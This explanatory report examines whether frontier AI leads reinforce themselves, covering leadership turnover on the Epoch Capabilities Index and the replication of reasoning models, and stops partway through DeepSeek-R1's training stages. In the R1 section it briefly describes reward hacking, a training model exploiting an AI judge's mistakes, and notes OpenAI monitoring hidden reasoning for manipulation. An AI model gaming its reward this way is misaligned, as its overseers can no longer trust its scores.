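# Turnover in frontier AI leadership since GPT-4 and whether AI leads reinforce themselves

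## What would it mean for a lead in AI to reinforce itself?

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) reinforces itself if being ahead tends to make a developer advance faster than its rivals. People in the industry have disagreed about whether this happens at least since the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Several developers have held first place since then, and rivals have usually matched a new ability within months. Some observers conclude from this that leads in AI do not reinforce themselves. Others expect that they will once AI systems do most AI research.

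A frontier lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the frontier, the highest level of general capability any model has reached. To train a model, the lab runs huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chips are the main input. A lab divides them among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research, and chips in use for one of these are unavailable for the others, as Gan notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

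Labs compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model is released when outsiders can first use it, whether through an app, a paid connection to the lab's servers, or a download of its parameters. Labs use their own models before releasing them, so the public frontier, which counts only released models, can be behind the true frontier. A turnover is a change in who holds the top place. "Model turnover" counts every new top model, while "lab turnover" counts only those from a different developer than the previous one.

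### Gap, lag and catch-up time

"Six months ahead" can mean several things. The economist Gan models two rival countries, but his definitions also apply to companies. The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the follower on a capability scale at a given date. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped improving.

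Suppose a leader scores 100 points in January and gains 5 points a month. In July it scores 130, and a follower reaches 100, so the gap is 30 points and the lag is six months. If the follower also gains 5 points a month, all of it through its own research, it needs six months to reach 130, so the catch-up time equals the lag.

Followers do not rely only on their own research, though. They hire the leader's staff, read its papers, imitate its products and train their models on the outputs of its models, and this flow of knowledge goes by the name of diffusion. Suppose that diffusion supplies 4 of the follower's 5 monthly points, and that it weakens in proportion as the gap closes, because less remains to copy. A leader that halted in July would then stay in front for about 12 months, twice the lag. The follower's first points would come quickly and its last ones at little more than 1 a month.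 Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (here 4/30, or 13 percent) and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt (here 4). Gan's main scenario has nearly the same proportions, but its six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments borrowed from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured the share that diffusion contributes.

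Now let the leader accelerate, so that its gain doubles every half-year, and let the follower retrace the same path exactly six months later.

| Date | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, year 1 | 130 | 100 | 30 | 6 months |
| January, year 2 | 190 | 130 | 60 | 6 months |
| July, year 2 | 310 | 190 | 120 | 6 months |

Someone who tracked only release dates would see a steady lead, even though the capability gap quadrupled in a year. Gan assumes a curve of this kind for the period in which AI takes over AI research. Capability runs from 0, where models automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. At the start, a six-month lag equals about 6 percent of the scale. When the leader reached the top, a follower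 repeating its path six months late would be less than a third of the way up.

The gap is a weak measure in one respect, because it depends on the scale. A different scoring rule could make the leader's three half-yearly steps in this example equal, and the gap would no longer grow, even though the models had not changed. The lag is easier to trust because it is measured in time, so rescaling the scores does not change it. Catch-up time is the most informative measure for a leader thinking of slowing down, but no one can observe it directly unless a leader stops.

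### When a lead feeds on itself

The exact condition is that the leader's advantage in speed rises with the size of its lead. In a simple form, with G for the capability gap,

change in G per month = c + (r − δ) × G.

Here c is any speed advantage the leader would have even without a lead, for instance from a richer parent company. Each point of lead adds r to the leader's speed and, through diffusion, δ to the follower's. A lead is self-reinforcing when r is larger than δ.

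A lead can last for years without meeting this condition. In the steady version of the example, the leader gains 5 points a month. The follower also gains 5, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion, so the leader stays ahead and the gap stays at 30. If a lucky discovery pushed the gap to 45, diffusion would rise to 6 points a month, the follower would gain 7 to the leader's 5, and the gap would shrink back toward 30. Suppose instead that each point of lead also added 0.2 points a month to the leader's speed. The same 15-point jump would then bring the leader 3 extra points a month and the follower only 2, so the gap would keep widening. What happens after a lead widens is therefore much better evidence of whether it reinforces itself than the fact that the same lab is still in front.

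A steady lag doesn't rule out reinforcement either. In the table above, the leader gains 30 points more than the follower in one half-year and 60 more in the next. If the leader improves faster because its models are better, its lead is reinforcing itself, even though the lag stays at six months.

Market share is a different matter. A company can keep customers through habit, price or distribution while its models fall behind, and it can lose them too. OpenAI made ChatGPT a household name, yet by May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, the rise of its rival Anthropic had left it playing catch-up. Sales bear on the question only if they feed back into capability, and that is one of four loops that people have proposed:

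- Revenue to compute: a lab with better models sells more, and so can pay for more chips to train the next ones.
- Users to data: more users leave more conversations and corrections to learn from.
- Success to talent: strong researchers prefer to join the lab with the best models and the most chips.
- Better models to faster research: a lab's strongest model, perhaps still unreleased, helps its staff build the successor.

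The revenue loop is the easiest to see. When Anthropic announced new funding in May 2026, it linked growing demand for its Claude models to agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites data advantages, concentrated talent and network effects as reasons why the first company to reach advanced capabilities "may capture the entire market". This is a claim about incentives, and the paper does not estimate how strong the loops are. Investors also fund companies that are behind. OpenAI was trying to catch up in the same months, and it had just raised $122 billion.

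Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, come closest to measuring whether the forces that widen a lead outweigh those that narrow it. They prove that every gap eventually closes if two conditions hold: returns to further investment shrink toward zero, and developers' improvements are large enough in proportion to how far behind they are. They then looked for the second condition in ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, from March 2024 to September 2026. When a developer was 10 rating points further behind its best rival in a skill such as coding or mathematics, its next release tended to improve by 4.8 points more. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked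 one fell by 53 percent.

This is good evidence that catch-up was the stronger force in that period for the qualities voters notice in released models. But some of the 4.8 points may reflect timing, because a lab that waits longer between releases will have fallen further behind and will also show a bigger jump when it releases. Raman and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

### A pitch deck and a leaked memo

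The clearest early statement that AI leads would become permanent comes from a pitch deck that Anthropic prepared for investors, which TechCrunch reported on in April 2023. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* excerpts the report, including the main figures. Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned a model with the working name "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, which would need about 10^25 FLOP and a billion dollars of spending over 18 months. Anthropic wrote in the deck that companies that trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

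*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes that line among statements of the view that automated research could make a lead insurmountable, but the line is only loosely connected to that view. Anthropic did describe its planned model as an "algorithm for AI self-teaching", but TechCrunch connected the phrase with constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a set of written principles. The reported passages don't explain why nobody could catch up. The deck also refers to "companies" in the plural, which fits a small group of labs pulling away from everyone else at least as well as it fits a single winner. The deck was also a pitch to investors, who would find a permanent lead attractive, for a round in which Anthropic raised $450 million.

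Within weeks, a document from inside Google made nearly the opposite case, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a barrier that protects a company from competitors. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), with a note that it was one employee's opinion and that the firm disagreed with it. *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer who had posted the document on an internal system in early April.

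Sernau's evidence was a few weeks of work by outsiders. In early March 2023 the parameters of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, leaked to the public. Within ten days a group at Stanford released a version that followed instructions, and a programmer showed how to do this training within hours on one consumer graphics card. The method, low-rank adaptation, replaces a full update of the model with a compressed one up to several thousand times smaller. A group from several universities then built a chatbot, Vicuna, for $300 and reported that it roughly matched Google's Bard. Sernau also argued that researchers were leaving Google for other companies so regularly that it should assume its rivals "know everything we know".

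The memo conflates the claim that knowledge leaks too fast for any lab to keep an edge with the claim that small, free models would overtake the large ones. The evidence for the second claim was weak even then. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 to grade the answers, a method Sernau himself called suspect, and they trained the model on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Their work showed how cheaply a follower can learn from a leader, but passing the leader is harder because the follower then has nobody left to copy.

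The deck and the memo also concern different periods, so they could both be right. Sernau's memo described the spring of 2023, while Anthropic's deck forecast what would follow the models of 2025/26.

### Three hypotheses

Lasting turnover is the hypothesis that catch-up forces keep leads short both before and after AI takes over AI research. Sernau's argument about departing staff supports it, at least as long as people carry the knowledge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the "durable lead assumption" in American policy, citing the price of running AI models, which fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments) between November 2022 and October 2024. Falling prices help followers offer older capabilities more than they help them match the current leader.

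Reinforcement throughout is the hypothesis that AI leads have been self-reinforcing since at least 2023, through revenue, data and talent if not yet through automated research. Frequent changes in which lab leads seem to count against this view. Its defenders can answer that labs keep their strongest models internal for a while, so public releases may not show who is ahead, or that reinforcement helps a leading group of labs pull away from the rest, even as labs within the group trade places.

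Reinforcement after automation is the hypothesis that leads become self-reinforcing only when AI does most AI research. Amadori and colleagues describe a strong version, in which the pace of progress comes to depend solely on how good a lab's best AI is at research, so any gap "could only grow over time". This version allows for no diffusion, but the hypothesis requires only that a lead speeds up the leader more than diffusion speeds up followers. Formal models of automated research give conflicting results on whether it would.

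| Hypothesis | Prediction until AI does most AI research | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting turnover | The top place changes hands often, and labs that are further behind improve faster | The same pattern, because followers' own models speed up their research too |
| Reinforcement throughout | A lab or small group in front at one date is further in front at the next | The same pattern, only stronger |
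| Reinforcement after automation | The top place changes hands often | One lab pulls away in capability, even if its calendar lead in months stays the same |

Lasting turnover and reinforcement after automation predict almost the same thing for the years since GPT-4, so a record of short leads counts against reinforcement throughout but does little to distinguish the other two. Telling those two apart requires evidence on whether labs that have already handed much of their research to AI are gaining on rivals that have handed over less.

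## Who has led since GPT-4, and for how long?

OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of every other released model for almost a year after March 2023. No model since has led for even a hundred days. But companies have held first place for much longer than their models have. Between September 2024 and June 2026, twelve models took first place. Ten were OpenAI's, and OpenAI led on 93 percent of the days.

These figures use data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. A lead on this index can be real, or it can come from noise, the mix of tests or the timing of a release, so it helps to know how Epoch calculates the score.

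### How the index works

No single benchmark can rank all the models since 2023, because current models get almost everything right on 2023's tests and GPT-4 would get almost nothing right on today's hardest ones. The ECI puts results from more than 50 benchmarks on one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

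Every model has one unknown number, its capability C. Every benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59 and 72 percent. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty well but is of little use for comparing models far above or below it, because they all score close to 100 or 0 percent.

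Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only benchmark results. Models that took both old and new tests allow it to put all the results on one scale. If a 2024 model scored 80 percent on an old test and 20 percent on a new one, Epoch can work out how much harder the new test is, and then compare a 2023 model that took only the old test with a 2026 model that took only the new one. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to enter the index.

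The scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. According to Epoch AI, the top score rose by about 6 points a year before September 2024 and has risen by about 14 a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At the faster pace, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

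The index has several weaknesses. Some results come from developers, who may report the flattering ones, although Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Developers can also tune a model for well-known benchmarks, and a model that excels in one field may score low overall. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab and one of the competitors, paid for the paper behind the method and supplied some of its authors, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product.

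Perfect scores are a more technical problem. The formula never reaches 100 percent, so Epoch replaces them with 99.9 percent. On the ARC-AGI curve, a score of 99.9 percent corresponds to a capability 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99 percent corresponds to 22 points above it. The fit combines many tests, so no single result moves a model that far, but the choice of replacement value matters most for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores. Tim H (2026) raised this objection in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, a few days after Epoch adopted the current version of the method.

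### Time at the top

For each model that beat all earlier ones on release, Epoch AI counted the days until another model did the same. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini with 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84. Seventeen models led after GPT-4, through June 2026, and their median lead was about seven weeks.

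GPT-4 led for a long time because its rivals were some way behind and OpenAI did not improve on it. In Epoch's scores, the best rival model of 2023, Anthropic's Claude Instant, was 5 points lower. The version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI announced in November 2023 scored 126.0, just under the original GPT-4's 126.2. A model's lead also ends when its own developer releases a better one, so a short lead doesn't necessarily mean that a rival caught up.

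Epoch treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, however small. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the 90 percent range for each model was more than 6 points wide, so the two were tied as far as anyone can tell. If Claude 3 Opus did not count as a new leader, OpenAI would have led for 464 straight days, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024. Epoch notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

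The scores also move when Epoch adds results and fits the whole index again. This has altered the order at the top at least twice:

- An Epoch AI dataset of models released up to 17 December 2025 had Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 at 152.0. In later data GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead, and the more powerful GPT-5.2 Pro, which the earlier dataset lacked, is further ahead still.
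- In the data behind the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the current leader with 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, was just below it with 161.0. By 1 September the scores were 161.7 and 162.5, so Fable 5 had been the leader since its release.

The study is retrospective because it applies the latest scores to past release dates. Someone who looked up the leader in the last days of 2025 could have found Google, although the study now counts those days as part of an OpenAI lead. Customers, investors and rival labs may have had a different view at the time of who was leading than the record now shows.

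### Seventeen new leaders, nine changes of lab

The study counted 17 new top models since GPT-4, and in many cases one OpenAI model replaced another. The Decoder's report on the study, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, nevertheless said that the lead "has changed hands 17 times" and that competition had become much fiercer. The study has no table of leads by lab, but one can be worked out from the list of record-setting models that Epoch published with its data of 1 September 2026.

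| Leading lab | Top models in this period | Start | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
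| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | at least 84 |

(The list gives 31 March 2025 as the date of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study's 98 days for o1 imply 25 March. The later date would move six days from Google to OpenAI.)

Of the 17 model turnovers, eight were OpenAI replacing its own model and nine were lab turnovers. Between the end of GPT-4's lead and June 2026, a lab's median unbroken lead was 78 days. This median understates how one-sided the period was, because the short leads belonged to OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI led on 662 of the 831 days, Anthropic on 124 and Google on 45. No other company has held first place. The closest was Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the top in July 2025.

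Several of OpenAI's entries are "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer and cost more. Excluding them, since they might have given OpenAI an advantage over labs without an equivalent, reduces the number of model turnovers. But every period in the lab table keeps the same start and end dates, because the standard GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were also ahead of everything their rivals had released. The standard GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only a quarter of a point.

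### Three equal labs taking turns

The lead can change hands often without any lab catching up to another. In a hypothetical case, three labs always have the same internal capability, which rises steadily by 14 ECI points a year. Each lab releases a model every 150 days, and the three labs' release dates are evenly staggered.

| Day | Lab that releases | Score of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 150.0 |
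| 50 | B | 151.9 |
| 100 | C | 153.8 |
| 150 | A | 155.8 |

Each model is 1.9 points better than the last because it is 50 days newer. It takes first place and keeps it for about seven weeks, the median in Epoch's study. No lab is ever ahead of the others, but the public ranking has a new leader from a different lab every time, which a reporter could describe as a fierce race. The margins are also realistic, since Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 by 2.0 points and GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by the same amount.

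One of these equal labs can look dominant just by releasing more often. If A releases a model every 50 days, while B and C still release every 150, B on day 25 and C on day 75, then A leads on 100 of every 150 days. OpenAI's share of the days could partly reflect more frequent releases, since it produced 12 of the 17 record-setting models after GPT-4.

But the record contradicts one implication of the example. If the labs are equal, every release should take first place, because it contains the newest work of a lab that is not behind. From October 2024 to May 2026, Anthropic released nine models that were each its best so far, from an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, and none took first place. They fell short of the leading model by about 1 to 4 points, or roughly one to three and a half months of progress at the pace of those years. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 150.0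 in November 2025, 109 days after GPT-5 reached that score.

Google's record is closer to the example. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both took first place on release, but an update in June 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 did not. OpenAI's lead in these years was therefore not only a matter of timing, at least over Anthropic, but it was small. An index of general capability may also slightly underrate Anthropic's models, which have been relatively stronger at software engineering than at mathematics.

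### Did OpenAI's lead grow?

OpenAI led for most of 21 months, so if its lead reinforced itself, its margin over the best rival should have tended to grow. The next table shows that margin on each day OpenAI set a record, based on Epoch's scores of 1 September.

| Date | OpenAI's new model | Best model from another lab | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 |
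| December 2024 | o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.5 |
| April 2025 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) | 1.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | 3.1 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 |
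| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.8 |

The margin was largest in December 2024, when OpenAI was the only lab with a strong reasoning model, and it was gone 98 days later, after OpenAI's rivals had built their own. For the rest of 2025 it stayed between about 2 and 3 points. In the spring of 2026 it grew from 1.2 to 5.8 points in eleven weeks, as a self-reinforcing lead would at first. Anthropic then took the lead from OpenAI with Claude Fable 5, which was 4.8 points better than the model Anthropic had released twelve days earlier.

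On the two occasions when OpenAI was furthest ahead, another lab passed it within 14 weeks. Two cases are not many, and each margin is uncertain by a few points. The margins also exaggerate OpenAI's lead, because they were measured when its model was new and its rivals' models were weeks or months old. They also exclude models that a lab was using but had not released. With those limits, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that a single lab's lead has reinforced itself since 2023. It does not count against the milder view that a small group pulls away from everyone else, because the same three companies have produced every top model since GPT-4.

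### June to December 2026

Anthropic narrowly kept first place on the ECI through the summer of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points of Claude Fable 5 in July, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 came within a point. At the start of September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it described in *GPT-6 Astra* as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

Whether GPT-6 Astra was the most capable model in September 2026 depended on the index. It ranked first on the ECI, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes its own Intelligence Index. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 61 points on that index, five fewer than Fable 5.1 and no more than GPT-5.6 Sol, so by this measure OpenAI had made no progress since July.

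The mix of tests probably accounts for much of the difference. Epoch also scores mathematics and software engineering separately. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Artificial Analysis also put Fable 5.1 ahead in coding, by 70 to 67 on a separate index for coding agents. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the current Intelligence Index as nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. None tests pure mathematics, so Astra's strength in that subject adds little to its score.

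The field was even closer in October. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October, two weeks after some of its partners had received it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 on the ECI, the closest Google had come to the top since February. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Sol had 168. Comparisons between months are only rough, because Astra had gained three points since September without a new release, and Fable 5.1 had gained two. Later that month Artificial Analysis announced that another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place on its index. All three labs could therefore claim the lead at some point in October, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly on the ECI and Google on the Artificial Analysis index.

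Epoch's new version of the method, introduced in November, expresses such close results as probabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although the two models had the same rounded score, and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A record of leads would be more informative if it used these probabilities throughout and counted a new leader only when the probability passed a threshold such as 90 percent. By that standard, the release of Opus 5.5 would not have changed who led.

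Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174. It led GPT-6 Astra by 5 points, or about four months of progress at the usual pace, which was the largest lead any lab had held since April. The score was also above Epoch's September trend line for reasoning models, which projected about 168 for that week, with a 90 percent range up to 174. Other leading models' scores had drifted up by two or three points since September, so part of the excess may come from the scoring. Bogaart and her colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they call the result "just one data point".

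OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasized professional work and lower costs more than being the most intelligent model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2, with Gemini 4 Carbon third at 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 just behind at 59. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 in robotics, in building interactive 3D scenes and in one of the two science tests. Artificial Analysis had revised its index since September, and the original GPT-6 Astra's score had dropped from 61 to about 57.

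*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the same two models hold the top places on the ECI. Hong gave them and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

By this count, the lead on the ECI has passed from one lab to another eleven times since March 2023, including twice in the last three months. Anthropic's lead from June lasted about twelve weeks. OpenAI's lead from September lasted less than ten weeks, and it was shared for part of that time. These two leads are much closer to the example of equal labs taking turns than OpenAI's earlier leads of 216 and 180 days were.

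## How fast were reasoning models replicated?

Reasoning models are the closest thing to a test of how one lab's advance spreads to others, which rankings don't show. OpenAI introduced a new training method in September 2024 and kept the details secret, so its rivals had to work them out. The Chinese lab DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on competition mathematics after 69 days and passed it on the ECI after 130 days. Other reasonable ways of measuring the lag give 34 to 201 days.

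### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) outlined how the company had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The training improved the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Two charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and with more computation on each problem.

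The charts used the AIME, a 15-problem math competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model until then, solved 9 percent of the 2024 problems on a single attempt. o1-preview solved 45 percent, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74 percent.

OpenAI also published several of o1-preview's chains of thought as examples. It did not publish the training problems, the scoring rules, the learning algorithm or the size of the model. Users saw only a model-written summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the raw text included "competitive advantage" and wanting to monitor it for signs of manipulation. Without the raw text, a rival could not easily train its own model on o1's reasoning.

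Rivals therefore knew roughly how well the approach worked, but not how to do it. Some may have started before September, because rumours about the project had already circulated under the codename "strawberry", as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) recalled in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

### Six companies in 165 days

| Date | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview | ECI |
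|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | not listed |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 76 | not listed |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 | 136.2 (January version) |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | 139.7 |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 130 | not listed |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 158 | 139.1 |
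| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 | 141.8 |

For comparison, Epoch AI gives o1-preview 135.8 points. Its Grok 3 entry dates from April 2025 and may not reflect the reasoning mode that xAI presented in February.

The earliest followers matched o1-preview only in some subjects. DeepSeek (2024) advertised "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics benchmarks. *Reasoning Revealed* reports DeepSeek's own figures, in which DeepSeek's model solved 52.5 percent of AIME problems to o1-preview's 44.6 and scored highest of the models compared on three of six tests. A forum post from the day of the launch, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, described the model as weaker on other tasks. The writer had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

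Alibaba's model followed a week later, under a licence that let anyone use it. Willison (2024) called it "clearly inspired" by o1. It was small for its scores, with 32.5 billion parameters, and The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* noted that it was particularly strong in mathematics. In January, DeepSeek-R1 became the first model from a company other than OpenAI to score above o1-preview on the whole ECI.

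### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is the best-documented of the followers. DeepSeek published the model's parameters with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which it later expanded. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, using problems with answers that a program can check. In mathematics, the model received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program ran a set of tests. The model also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and final answer between the right markers, but the reasoning itself was not scored. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model as the judge at this stage because a model in training tends to find and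 exploit a judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

The learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For every question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A is the advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On an easier question with 12 correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so rare successes and rare failures have the largest effect.

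If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, no answer's score differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why the starting model matters so much. Before training, the model averaged 15.6 percent on the AIME. At that success rate, at least one of 16 answers is correct 93 percent of the time. At a 1 percent success rate, that falls to 15 percent, and most of the computation is wasted.

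GRPO then adjusts the parameters to raise the average, over the group, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD.

Here ρ is the probability that the updated model writes the answer, divided by the probability at the time the answer was generated. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that a few lucky answers cannot change the model too much in one update. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for part of R1's training, so making a correct answer more likely stopped improving the training objective once the answer was 11 times as likely as before. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β, set to 0.001, penalises that movement slightly.

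The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it doesn't need the second model. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO once researchers had tuned one of its settings, so the choice of GRPO does not explain R1's success.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent with a majority vote among 16 answers. The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had trained the model on examples of self-correction. DeepSeek highlights a sudden rise in "wait" after step 8,000 as an "aha moment". DeepSeek doubled the permitted length of an answer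 at about the same point, which may explain part of the rise.

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English and Chinese, and did poorly on ordinary requests. DeepSeek trained the final R1 in four further stages, and tested the result of each:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | Imitation of a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 50.1 |
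| After stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers and on general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 |

(AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge to compare answers to everyday requests.)

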